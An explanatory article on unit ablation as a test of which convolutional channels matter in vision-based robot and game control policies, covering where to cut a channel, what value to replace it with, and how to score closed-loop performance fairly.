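# Unit ablation as a test of which neurons matter in vision-based control policies

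## What a channel is and what removing one tests

Unit ablation tests which parts of a trained neural network its performance depends on. An experimenter switches off one small part, typically one convolutional channel, leaves everything else unchanged, runs the network on its task again and records how much worse it does. The networks here are vision-based control policies, which map what an agent observes (camera images or video game frames) to an action.

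### From a camera frame to an action

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained a small vision-based control policy. It uses one camera to move a simulated robot arm to a target whose position changes every episode. Each frame is given to the policy as three 64-by-64 grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

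The first layer is convolutional, which means that it slides a set of filters across the frame. A filter is a small block of weights, say five pixels by five across the three colours, or 75 weights in all. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products plus a constant (the bias). For each filter, the results form a new grid, and a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces the negative numbers with zero. This grid is a channel, the output map of one filter. Its values are high where the patch of the frame resembled the filter's pattern and zero where it didn't. If the weights favour red over green and blue, the channel is a rough map of where the red things are. Training sets the weights, and so determines each filter's pattern.

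The second convolutional layer works the same way, but its input is the first layer's channels instead of colours. Each of its filters spans all of those channels, so one first-layer channel can contribute to every channel in the second layer.

The policy then flattens the second layer's grids into one list of numbers and passes it to a fully connected layer, where each neuron takes a weighted sum of the whole list. In some versions, Dai and colleagues added proprioception to the list, meaning direct readings of the arm's joints. The next layer is recurrent, which many policies do without. It carries numbers from one time step to the next, so the policy can still act on a target that the arm now hides from the camera. A last fully connected layer produces the action, which for the Fetch, one of the two robots, consists of one of five settings for each of three directions of movement. The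 arm moves, the camera delivers another frame, and the cycle repeats between six and seven times a second.

"Unit" is the general word for whatever the experimenter removes as one piece: a channel, or a single neuron in a fully connected layer.

### The score and the test

To say that a policy does worse, one needs a score. After each step the simulator issues a reward, which in the reaching task is 1 when the arm comes within 10 centimetres of the target's centre and 0 otherwise. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

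R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is slightly below 1; Dai and colleagues used 0.99. An arm that reaches its target on its sixth action gets a return of about 0.95, and one that reaches it on its twelfth gets about 0.90. The success rate is a cruder measure, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task at all. Dai and colleagues measured it over a fixed grid of targets (80 for the Fetch), allowing 20 time steps for each. Damage that slows the arm can therefore lower the return without changing the success rate, as long as the arm still reaches the target in time.

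Write J for whichever score one has chosen, averaged over many rollouts, a rollout being one episode in which the policy acts in its environment. Now pick a channel c. Run the intact policy and record J. Then run the same policy, without retraining it, while overwriting channel c with zeros at every position and every time step from the first frame to the last, and record J again. The importance of the channel is the difference:

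I(c) = J(intact) − J(c ablated)

Suppose the arm reaches 78 of 80 targets with the policy intact and 38 with channel c removed. Then I(c) is 40/80, or 0.5. A value near zero means that removal made little difference, and a negative value means that the policy did better without the channel. Removal can improve performance, at least on part of a test. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed one neuron from a small classifier of handwritten digits and saw its accuracy on fives rise by 5.7%, although accuracy over all digits fell by 25.4 percentage points. Removing every unit, one at a time, is called a sweep.

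Zeroing a channel for a single frame would leave its earlier contributions in the recurrent layer, so the test zeroes it for whole episodes. Whole episodes are also needed because the policy's actions determine its next frame (closed-loop evaluation). A slightly wrong move at step three changes the frame at step four, and the error may then grow or the policy may correct it. Comparing the policy's outputs on recorded frames (open-loop evaluation) misses both possibilities. Zero is one of several possible replacements for the channel's activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) also lists the unit's average activation and its activation on another input, and the choice can change the result.

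### Why this counts as an intervention

A channel's activity can match an arm's movement without causing it. For example, a channel may activate whenever the target is on the left, and the arm may move left whenever the channel activates. The target's position drives both, so they would occur together just as reliably if the layers above ignored the channel.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims of this kind using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, which means that A and B occur together. The next is intervention, which means that changing A changes B. The top rung is counterfactual, which means that for a particular input, changing A would have changed B. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Recording a channel alongside the arm's movements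 yields an association. Ablation is an intervention, because the experimenter sets the channel's value and the target's position no longer affects it.

A unit's importance can't be read off its weights either. In *Skeletonization*, a paper from the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky listed several reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may not matter. Its effects may cancel out, the units it feeds may already be near their limit or have only weak connections of their own, or its activity may vary so little that a constant could replace it. They then trained a small network with four inputs, whose correlations with the right answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The network needed only the first input, but the trained weights followed the correlations (3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01), which made the second input seem to matter too. When they removed the inputs one at a time, the error rose by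 5.36 without the first and by almost nothing without any of the others.

Saliency maps, another common tool, colour each pixel of a frame by how strongly the network's output depends on it. The usual kind takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, so it changes nothing in the network and describes only how the output would respond to tiny changes in that frame. A second kind, occlusion, covers one patch of the image after another and measures how far the output shifts. This changes the image rather than a channel, and a shifted output on one frame may not stop the arm from reaching its target. The cover can also confuse the network. When Dai and colleagues covered patches with a blur, some of their agents mistook the blur for the target.

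Another way to test an agent is to change the scene, such as by dimming the light or making the surfaces shiny, and watch what the agent does. Dai and colleagues call such trials "unit tests", a software term unrelated to units in a network, and point out that they treat the agent as a black box. They work even when the tester can't inspect the policy's weights. Ablation is a white-box test, since it requires access to the network's internals to overwrite a number partway through the computation. Both tests can use the same score, J. Changing the scene may reveal that a policy fails, while an ablation sweep is a way to find which of its parts the policy relies on.

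### What a drop in score establishes

If I(c) is large, and too large to be due to chance, it shows only that this trained network needs channel c under these test conditions, with the rest of the network unchanged.

A unit's measured importance depends on how often the test inputs require it and on the choice of J. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network on a rule with one exception, which covered one of the sixteen possible inputs. One hidden unit handled the rule and another handled the exception. The estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit, even though the network could not get the exceptional case right without the exception unit. When they scored the network by squared error instead of absolute error, the order flipped, with 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. Similarly, a channel that matters only for targets in one far corner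 of the table will look minor on an even grid of targets and vital on a test of that corner. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes ablation as suggesting "necessity on a distribution".

Necessity is not sufficiency. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a component as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component does, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. With two channels, A and B, and the rest of the policy in working order:

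- The arm arrives only if A locates the target *and* B locates the gripper: A is necessary but not sufficient.
- The arm arrives if A *or* B locates the target: A is sufficient but not necessary.

In the second case, I(A) and I(B) are zero, yet removing both channels would ruin the policy, so a zero doesn't show that a channel is idle. (Neurologists describe the same kind of result in terms of the damage, which can be confusing. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* calls a lesion that impairs a function *sufficient* for the impairment.) Testing whether a channel is sufficient for a behaviour requires a different experiment, in which the experimenter copies the channel's normal activation into a run that otherwise lacks the relevant information and checks whether the behaviour returns.

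A drop in performance also doesn't show what the channel represents. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the processor of an old Atari console and removed its transistors one at a time to see whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and removing some of them stopped only one game because that game depended on an operation the others didn't need. A neuroscientist with only these data might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specific to Space Invaders. Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have been more informative if they had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation, so test conditions matter here too. *Necessary,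 Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes the same point about attention heads, which are components of transformer networks: the damage from removing a head doesn't show what information it carries or why the model needs it.

A drop in performance after removing channel c does not show that training had to produce that channel. Meyes and colleagues removed filters from VGG-19, a large image classifier, then retrained the network. A single episode of retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even with up to 80% of one layer's filters removed. If the remaining filters can compensate that quickly, a policy trained from a different random start may well solve the same task without any counterpart to channel c.

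### Ancestry, and the other meaning of "ablation"

Ablation is older than computers. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts how Pierre Flourens, a French physician, removed parts of animals' brains and found that animals without a cerebellum lost their balance and coordination. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) credits Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, with bringing the word "ablation" to engineered systems. The formula for I(c) comes from research in the late 1980s on pruning, which makes networks smaller. Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it, which is I(c) with error in place of performance. Computing that took a complete pass through the training data for every unit, so they imagined a gate on each unit, at 1 for normal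 and 0 for removed, and estimated relevance from the slope of the error at 1. Le Cun, Denker and Solla scored single weights with second derivatives to avoid assuming that a big weight is an important one. Pruning is meant to find units that can be removed, whereas an ablation sweep is mostly of interest for the ones that can't.

In most machine-learning papers, however, an "ablation study" means leaving out a component, training the reduced network from scratch and comparing it with the full one, usually to show that the component helps. This tests whether a network can learn the task without the component, whereas unit ablation tests whether a trained network uses it. The designers of DETR, a network that finds objects in images, lost 3.9 percentage points of average precision when they left out the whole encoder, the stage that processes the image features. They lost 8.2 when they took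 predictions from the first block of the decoder, the stage that turns those features into detections, instead of the last. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the decoder's attention to be more fragile than the encoder's. But when they set half of the attention weights in one stage of the trained network to zero, the score for box overlap fell by 39 points for the encoder and by 26 for the decoder's attention to the image. The sizes of these drops can't be compared directly with DETR's because the two studies used different scores and removed different things. Still, the reversal is what one would expect if a network trained without an encoder learns to manage without one, while a network that loses half of its encoder's attention weights after training has no chance to adjust.

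## Where to cut a channel and what to put in its place

To remove channel c, an experimenter must choose where in the network to interrupt it and what value to put there. The same channel can look essential with one replacement value and irrelevant with another.

### Four places to cut

In the small network that Dai and colleagues trained, one can cut a first-layer channel at the filter's weights, the weighted sums before the ReLU, the activation after it, or the weights the next layer applies to the channel.

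Zeroing a filter's weights leaves its bias in place, so the channel can still output a constant. If all 75 weights are zero but the bias is 0.4, the channel outputs 0.4 at every position, a replacement value the experimenter didn't choose. A negative bias doesn't cause this problem, because the ReLU turns it into zero. Setting the bias to zero as well gives the same result as zeroing the activation.

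Many vision networks also have a normalisation layer between the filter and the ReLU. Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean μ, divides by a stored standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β, so it turns a zero into β − γμ/σ. With μ = −1, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.2, the result is 0.7. Some pruning methods use this leftover constant on purpose. They push γ to zero, so that the block's output becomes β, which training has adjusted to keep the pruned network's loss low (Li and Janson, 2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*). Layer normalisation computes its mean and spread from the current activations of many channels together, so zeroing one channel before this layer rescales all the others, and the test no longer isolates one channel.

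Setting a channel to zero has the same effect before or after the ReLU, because the ReLU of zero is zero. The position matters when the channel is replaced with its average. Suppose a channel's sum before the ReLU is −3 on half of the frames and +3 on the other half. Its average is 0 before the ReLU and 1.5 after it, so someone who averages before the ReLU and writes the result there has unknowingly run a zero ablation. An average taken after the ReLU can be written on either side, because it is never negative and the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

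The last option is to zero the weights that the next layer applies to the channel. Each second-layer filter has one set of weights for each first-layer channel, and zeroing every filter's set for channel c has exactly the same effect as zeroing the channel, as long as nothing else uses the channel's output. For a second-layer channel in Dai and colleagues' network, the weights to zero are a set of columns in the fully connected layer, one for each position in the channel's grid.

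Skip connections break this equivalence. A block with a skip connection outputs x + F(x), where x is its input and F is the layers inside it. A channel in x reaches the later layers by two routes, through F and around it. Zeroing the channel in x cuts both routes, but zeroing the slice of weights that F applies to the channel leaves the route around F intact. Zeroing channel c in the output of F doesn't fully remove channel c from the block's output either, because x still adds its own channel c to the sum. Li and Janson describe a network as a graph in which computations are points and connections are edges. Overwriting a point's output is the same as overwriting it on every edge that leaves the point, whereas overwriting it on a single edge tests only one route.

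In a sweep over channels, the safest place to cut is after the normalisation and the ReLU, before the channel's output is used anywhere else in the network. Cutting only one of the routes that carry that output makes sense when the question is about that route.

### A hook that zeroes one channel

Deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch, which Dai and colleagues used, let the experimenter attach a hook to a layer. A hook is a function that runs every time the layer does and can change its output:

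```
value = 0.0                        # what to write into channel c

function cut(output):              # output: batch, channel, height, width
    new = copy(output)
    new[:, c, :, :] = value
    return new

attach cut to the first ReLU
for each test target:
    reset the simulator and the recurrent state
    run one whole episode
detach cut
```

The policy recomputes this layer for every frame, so the hook acts at every time step without any code to track time. Cutting at a single step, as researchers have done with an agent for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, requires a step counter. A permanent change to the weights, as in an experiment on the platform game CoinRun, needs no hook. The easiest mistake is to forget the last line, which leaves two channels missing when the next one is tested. A good check is to have the hook write back the channel's own activation. If the policy always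 takes its most probable action and the targets are fixed, as in Dai and colleagues' tests, the score should not change.

### Zero, the mean, and what each one tests

Consider a channel that outputs 2.0 at every position on every image. A later unit multiplies it by 1.5, adds a quantity s that comes from other channels and varies between 0 and 1 with the position of the target, and adds a bias of −2.5. Its output is

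ReLU(1.5 × 2.0 + s − 2.5) = 0.5 + s

so it passes on the target's position. Zero ablation of the constant channel turns this into ReLU(s − 2.5), which is 0 whatever s is. The later unit falls silent, the policy loses the target, and the constant channel gets a high importance score. Mean ablation writes in 2.0, the channel's average, and changes nothing. The channel carried an offset and no information about the image. All the information was in s, and zeroing destroyed it by shutting the unit that s passes through.

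Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Zero ablation tests whether the policy still works if the channel contributes nothing, which is what someone who wants to delete the channel needs to know. Here the answer is no, unless they also add 3.0 to the later unit's bias. Mean ablation tests whether the policy uses the channel's variation from frame to frame, which is usually what someone wants to know when they ask what the policy gets out of the camera image.

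A channel's mean activation can be computed over all frames and positions, giving one number to write everywhere, or over frames separately at each position, giving a grid of values. If a channel outlines the edge of a table that never moves, the grid reproduces the outline exactly and the ablation has no effect, while the single number replaces the outline with a uniform value. The grid is better for testing what the policy gets from changes in the scene. The frames should come from the intact policy under the test conditions, because an average from clean images is the wrong baseline for a test with noisy ones.

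The mean can also be a less realistic replacement than zero. After a ReLU, a channel that detects the target may be 8.0 on the 2% of positions that the target covers and 0 everywhere else. Its mean is 0.16, and no image produces 0.16 across the entire frame, whereas the channel already outputs zero wherever the target is absent. Zeros are also common in networks trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training. Li and Janson point out that dropout makes zero ablation more accurate but also encourages the network to spread the same computation over many units, which makes each one harder to interpret.

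### A value from another frame

Instead of a constant, one can substitute the channel's output on another frame. Cirillo and colleagues call this interchange ablation; when the frame is drawn at random, it is commonly called resample ablation. Every substituted value is then one the channel really produces, but it also carries information about the other frame, which is wrong for the current one.

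Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* removes the component's information about the current input. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives a contradictory mixture unlike anything in training. In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a moderate loss. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier puts 100% on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. In the reaching task, an arm that has lost the target's position might hover over the middle of the table, while an arm with a swapped channel moves straight to the wrong side. The swap would lower the score more, even though both arms have lost the same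 information.

A deliberate swap can be informative for the same reason. Cirillo and colleagues used an image network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. While it processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one early module with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and its answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Such a swap tests what information a component's activation can pass to the rest of the network, and the choice of the second input determines which information is tested. Li and Janson note that with text, it takes ingenuity to construct a second input that differs only in the relevant respect. This is easy in a simulator, which can render the same scene with only the target moved.

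In closed-loop evaluation, if the hook draws a new random frame at every step, the channel flickers in a way it never would with a smoothly moving arm. Playing back the channel's activations from one complete recorded episode avoids this.

### The best possible constant

Li and Janson propose a fourth replacement, which they call optimal ablation. It is the constant a* that does the least damage:

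a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact network's output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. The loss at a* measures how well the network could do without any information from this component. Among all replacements that don't depend on the input, a* gives the smallest expected loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses of individual constants, and an average can't be smaller than its smallest member. None of these replacements carries information about the input, so any damage beyond that of a* is spoofing.

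They tested this in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences that mention two people and must end with the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So about 89% of the median component's loss under zero ablation was not due to missing information. They also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared each ranking with one from matched swaps, in which other names replaced the two in the sentence. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

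These components were attention heads and whole transformer blocks. Their outputs have no special reason to be near zero, unlike those of a ReLU channel, so zeroing may well be less harmful in a convolutional policy than these figures suggest. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement if everything downstream is linear and the loss is squared error, but a policy with several more layers, a recurrent state and a choice between discrete actions is far from linear.

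Using a fitted constant on a policy also takes some adaptation, because the loss L is an open-loop measure that compares outputs on fixed inputs. One can fit a* on recorded frames by matching the ablated policy's action probabilities to the intact policy's, and then measure J in rollouts. But a* is guaranteed to be optimal only for L, and a different constant may give a better J over a whole episode. If the replacement is a single number, one can try a dozen values in rollouts and keep the best, as long as the final score uses different targets. L also counts every departure from the intact output as damage, so it can't register an improvement, whereas J can.

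Li and Janson acknowledge two limits. If a component normally conveys exact information, there may be no neutral constant, in which case some spoofing remains. Fitting the constant may also activate mechanisms that the intact network did not use for the task, although Li and Janson think this is unlikely when the task is complex.

### Activations that training never produced

All these replacements may put later layers into states that never occur in normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the activations of two units are plotted as a point on a plane, and all natural points lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the natural point (r, 0) and the second from the natural point (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside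 the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the centre, even though each coordinate occurs naturally on its own. Such combinations are certain to stay within the natural region only if it is a box aligned with the axes, in which the units vary independently.

Leaving the natural range does not by itself invalidate a test. Grant and colleagues call a change harmless when the next layer's weights cancel it, because nothing downstream differs. They call a change pernicious when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a unit or circuit that is silent on natural inputs. Their example is a small network with four inputs and only four natural patterns. Class A contains (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B contains (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One hidden ReLU unit adds the first two inputs and subtracts the last two, which never gives more than zero on a natural pattern, so the unit stays silent. Grant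 and colleagues then shift the pattern (0, 0, 1, 0) by the average difference between the classes. The network's answer changes from B to A, as an experimenter would hope, but the entire effect runs through the normally silent unit, so the test would seem to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses on natural inputs.

They did not study zero ablation, but their network illustrates a problem with it. The third input is 1 in all four patterns, so it is another constant channel. Zeroing it raises the silent unit to 1.0 for both class A patterns. This activates a unit that should have stayed silent, whereas zeroing a constant in the earlier example silenced a unit that should have been active. Mean ablation would avoid both errors because it leaves a constant channel unchanged.

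The effects may also stay hidden. In an extended version of the network, the same shift looks harmless while a separate context input is below 0.75, but above 0.75 the network gives a third answer, C. Without the shift, the network would not give C at any context value below 1. By analogy, a channel that seems unimportant under the simulator's standard lighting might turn out to matter in another test condition only because of effects the ablation triggered.

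In experiments on language models, Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention moved activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from each other. They do not conclude that the methods are invalid. Li and Janson go further, arguing that nearly every intervention on an internal component is off-distribution, since the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. They judge a replacement by whether it misleads the later layers. The two positions are compatible, and both support what Grant and colleagues call a ReLU-pattern audit, which checks whether the ablation activates units that are silent in normal operation. For a policy, the audit should use recorded frames, because in a rollout the ablated policy may move the arm into unusual positions, and the resulting frames would activate normally silent units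 even if the replacement itself did not.

### Evidence against the mean as a default

Some evidence favours zero over the mean, contrary to the argument so far. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied networks that score a chatbot's answers for use in training. They replaced the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation all at once, either with zeros or with their means. They tested six model sizes trained on three different objectives, with three training runs for each of the 18 combinations. The reported variance was larger with mean ablation in 17 of the 18. Average accuracy ranged from 48% to 68% with zeros and from 7% to 79% with means. They chose zero ablation for the rest of their work because it was more stable.

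The result is surprising, since one would expect zero to do the most damage to neurons whose average is far from zero. The task is to pick the better of two answers, so a model that has only lost information should score about 50%. An accuracy of 7% means that the model ranked most pairs backwards, or gave both answers the same score and got no credit for ties. In either case, replacing activations with their means did more than remove information. Setting thousands of neurons to their averages at once may create a combination that no text produces, which is the same problem as in the circle example but in many more dimensions.

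It is unclear how far this carries over to a channel sweep, because a sweep replaces one unit at a time. Stable results can also be inaccurate. Zeroing the constant channel from the earlier example would give a large, misleading drop every time. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that the mean is always the less disruptive choice, particularly for groups of units.

### Holding a recurrent state at its average

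Dai and colleagues used both replacements in the same work. The recurrent layer in their policies is an LSTM, whose memory is two lists of numbers, the hidden state and the cell state. To find out whether the policies relied on this memory, they fixed both states at their averages over normal operation and reran the test targets. They used averages rather than zero because the network might have learned to use the state as a constant offset, in which case zeroing it would have lowered performance even if the policy remembered nothing.

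The table gives the success rates for all eight training settings, averaged over training runs. Domain randomisation means the simulator kept changing colours and textures during training. The Jaco is the second of the two robot arms, and its task is harder because the target can be anywhere in a volume of space instead of on a table.

| Robot | Domain randomisation | Proprioception | Intact | State held at average |
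|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | no | no | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Fetch | no | yes | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Fetch | yes | no | 0.983 | 0.658 |
| Fetch | yes | yes | 0.997 | 0.838 |
| Jaco | no | no | 0.995 | 0.919 |
| Jaco | no | yes | 0.995 | 0.943 |
| Jaco | yes | no | 0.650 | 0.422 |
| Jaco | yes | yes | 0.991 | 0.746 |

Policies trained without randomisation lost at most 0.076, while those trained with it lost between 0.159 and 0.325, with the largest loss for the Fetch without proprioception. Averaging preserves a fixed offset, so the loss of one can't explain these drops. The randomised policies probably used something that changed over the episode, though Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to say what they used it for. Some of the drop could also be spoofing, because the average of many states may not be a state the LSTM ever enters.

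Another of their tests shows how much the replacement matters. When they put the LSTM's original, untrained weights back into the finished policies, nearly all of them still performed well. An LSTM with untrained weights still carries information from one frame to the next, unlike a fixed state, so this result doesn't show that the recurrent layer is unimportant. The policies could do without its training, but the randomised ones still needed its memory.

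Dai and colleagues swept the convolutional channels by setting their activations to zero. This is easier to defend after a ReLU, where zero is an ordinary value, than for an LSTM state. But a channel with a constant offset would look important in such a sweep even if it conveyed nothing about the image.

### Choosing a replacement

The replacement value should depend on the question. Setting a channel to zero tests whether it can be deleted. Replacing a channel or recurrent state with its mean over intact rollouts tests whether the policy uses what it conveys about the scene. Replacing a channel's activation with the one from a matched frame that differs in only one respect, such as the target's position, tests whether the policy uses that particular information from the channel.

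In a sweep, it is worth running both zero and mean ablation on the same targets and comparing the two rankings. A rank correlation summarises the agreement, but it includes the order of channels that score near zero, which is mostly noise, so the channels near the top are worth checking individually. If channel A scores 0.45 with zero ablation and 0.42 with mean ablation, the choice of replacement hardly matters. If channel B scores 0.40 with zero and 0.00 with mean, it supplies a constant offset. If channel C scores 0.02 with zero and 0.30 with mean, it is probably inactive most of the time, and the mean has inserted a signal that the later layers don't normally receive.

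When the two replacements produce different drops in J, the missing information can account for at most the smaller drop, apart from chance, because both replacements remove everything the channel carries about the current frame. If replacing the channel with some constant keeps J at the intact level, the policy did not need the channel's variation in those rollouts.

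## Re-evaluating the agent and ruling out chance

The importance score I(c) is the difference between two measurements of J. It can miss real damage if J measures the wrong thing, or show damage that isn't there if J is estimated from too few episodes.

### What to measure

Most robotics papers score a policy by its success rate. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends also reporting other metrics and describing how the policy fails. A maze-solving agent shows why this matters for ablation.

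Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained an agent for a game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Some of the agent's convolutional layers are bilinear, meaning that they multiply the outputs of two convolutions instead of passing one through a ReLU. When the researchers knocked out the whole last bilinear layer, the agent still solved its mazes but took more steps on average, so measuring only the success rate would make the layer look almost unimportant. A skip connection around the layer may explain why the damage was so mild. When they knocked out all the bilinear convolutions, the agent failed to find the cheese within its limit of 200 steps.

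The evaluation used 20 mazes, which is few for a claim that success is unaffected. An agent that fails 14% of the time has a 5% chance of solving all 20, so the true failure rate of an agent with a perfect score could still be as high as 14%.

Counting steps requires a rule for failed episodes. Suppose the intact agent solves ten easy mazes in 30 steps each and ten hard ones in 90 steps each, for an average of 60. The ablated agent takes 40 steps on each easy maze and fails all the hard ones. Its average over solved mazes is 40 steps, which makes it look faster than the intact agent, but if each failure counts as 200 steps, its average is 120.

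The discount factor γ determines how the discounted return balances success against speed. An agent that finishes at step 120 instead of step 60 gets a return 0.25 lower if γ is 0.99, but only 0.05 lower if γ is 0.999. Long tasks can also be evaluated with a progress score that gives partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, point out that a policy that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero.

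It also helps to record how the agent fails. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a driving policy in 433 simulated scenes and counted those in which it scored zero. When they removed the speed controller that limits the car's speed behind another vehicle, the count rose from 35 to 103. Most of the increase came from front collisions, which rose from 15 to 76, while departures from the road or route rose only from 16 to 19. A speed controller is not a unit, but the same breakdown works for a channel, and researchers have used failure counts by cause to test a claim about channels in CoinRun. The categories don't cover every failure, though. *PACE-Bench* (2026) sorted the failed episodes of three robot policies by the missing stage, such as the approach or the grasp, and between 14.5% and 25.7% of each policy's failures fitted no category.

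Reducing one kind of failure may not make a policy succeed more often. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), Abbas and Seraj studied a vision-language-action policy, which acts on camera images and a written instruction. When stacking three cubes, the policy often closed its empty gripper above the stack. One edit to the weights cut these closures from 73 to 5, but successes only rose from 16 to 17 out of 32 episodes because the policy still could not reliably place the third cube.

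The most sensitive measure is the change in the policy's action probabilities. If p(a) is the intact policy's probability of action a on some frame and q(a) the ablated policy's, a common summary is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

The sum runs over all actions, and D is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. But a large D doesn't always mean a large change in behaviour. Suppose there are two actions and the policy always takes the more probable one. If ablation lowers the first action's probability from 0.99 to 0.70, D is 0.31 but the policy still takes that action. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 makes the policy switch to the second action, although D is only 0.0008.

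### Why recorded frames can hide damage

Experimenters usually compare action probabilities in open loop, on recorded frames. This is fast and needs no simulator, but a policy can pass such a test and still fail at the task.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, report a striking case. They tested a robot policy with and without readings of the arm's own state on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. On recorded demonstrations, the version without readings was as accurate as the full one, with a ratio of errors between 0.93 and 1.03. When it controlled the arm, it failed most of the time:

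| Task suite | Success with joint readings | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.4% | 33.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 18.2% |
| Goal | 96.8% | 44.0% |
| Long | 85.2% | 2.0% |

This experiment removed an input instead of a unit, and probably did so before training, but it still shows how much an open-loop score can miss. Chen and colleagues think the recorded frames were easy because LIBERO's scenes are fixed, so the policy can largely work out the arm's position from the image.

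They also took snapshots of failed episodes just before the grasp and let each policy continue from there. The full policy succeeded in 94.4% of these continuations, so the situations were recoverable, but the policy without readings succeeded in only 5.6%. The policy without readings succeeded in 38.9% of continuations when it started from snapshots of the full policy's successful episodes. Its earlier actions had therefore made its task harder, but it still failed most of the time from a good position.

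A simple model shows how small errors grow. Suppose each action adds an error of 1 millimetre to the arm's position, and each step multiplies the existing error by a factor k:

eₜ₊₁ = k·eₜ + 1 mm

If the policy partly corrects itself, so that k is 0.8, the error levels off at about 5 millimetres. If k is 1.2, the error reaches 19 centimetres after 20 steps, enough to miss a target with a 10-centimetre tolerance. An open-loop test measures the same 1 millimetre in both cases. In a real task, k is not constant. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) found that whether a small action error grows or dies out depends on the robot's state. A channel that matters mainly in unstable states could therefore look harmless in an average over all recorded frames.

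Larger errors also take the agent into states the recordings don't contain. In *When to Ask for Help* (2026), a robot policy came within centimetres of the right action on recorded frames it had not trained on. Yet every live episode failed within 23 steps, when the policy commanded a position the arm could not reach.

Research on driving has found the same weakness across many policies. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) reported that prediction error on recordings was only weakly related to driving quality. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 models and harder routes. The two error measures that did best in the earlier work had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with a score for live driving. Their own measure, which gives more weight to frames where the model is uncertain, reached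 0.69. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), the policy that looked most robust to faulty sensor readings in open loop was the most fragile in closed loop.

Open-loop tests are therefore useful for deciding which channels to test first, but importance has to come from live episodes.

### Giving both agents the same test

The intact and ablated agents should face the same episodes, with the same target positions or mazes and the same random seeds. Otherwise one agent may get easier targets.

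Matching the seed and the episode number doesn't guarantee that the intact and damaged agents start from the same state. Islam (2026), in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran four LIBERO episodes at a time in parallel slots, using scripted controllers that finished early in some slots and late in others. The second batch should have used starting states 4, 5, 6 and 7, but it used 20, 5, 22 and 7, apparently because slots with short episodes had moved ahead in the list. This problem is likely in ablation tests because a damaged agent tends to run until the time limit while the intact one finishes early. The remedy is to set the starting state explicitly for every episode and to log the state the simulator actually used.

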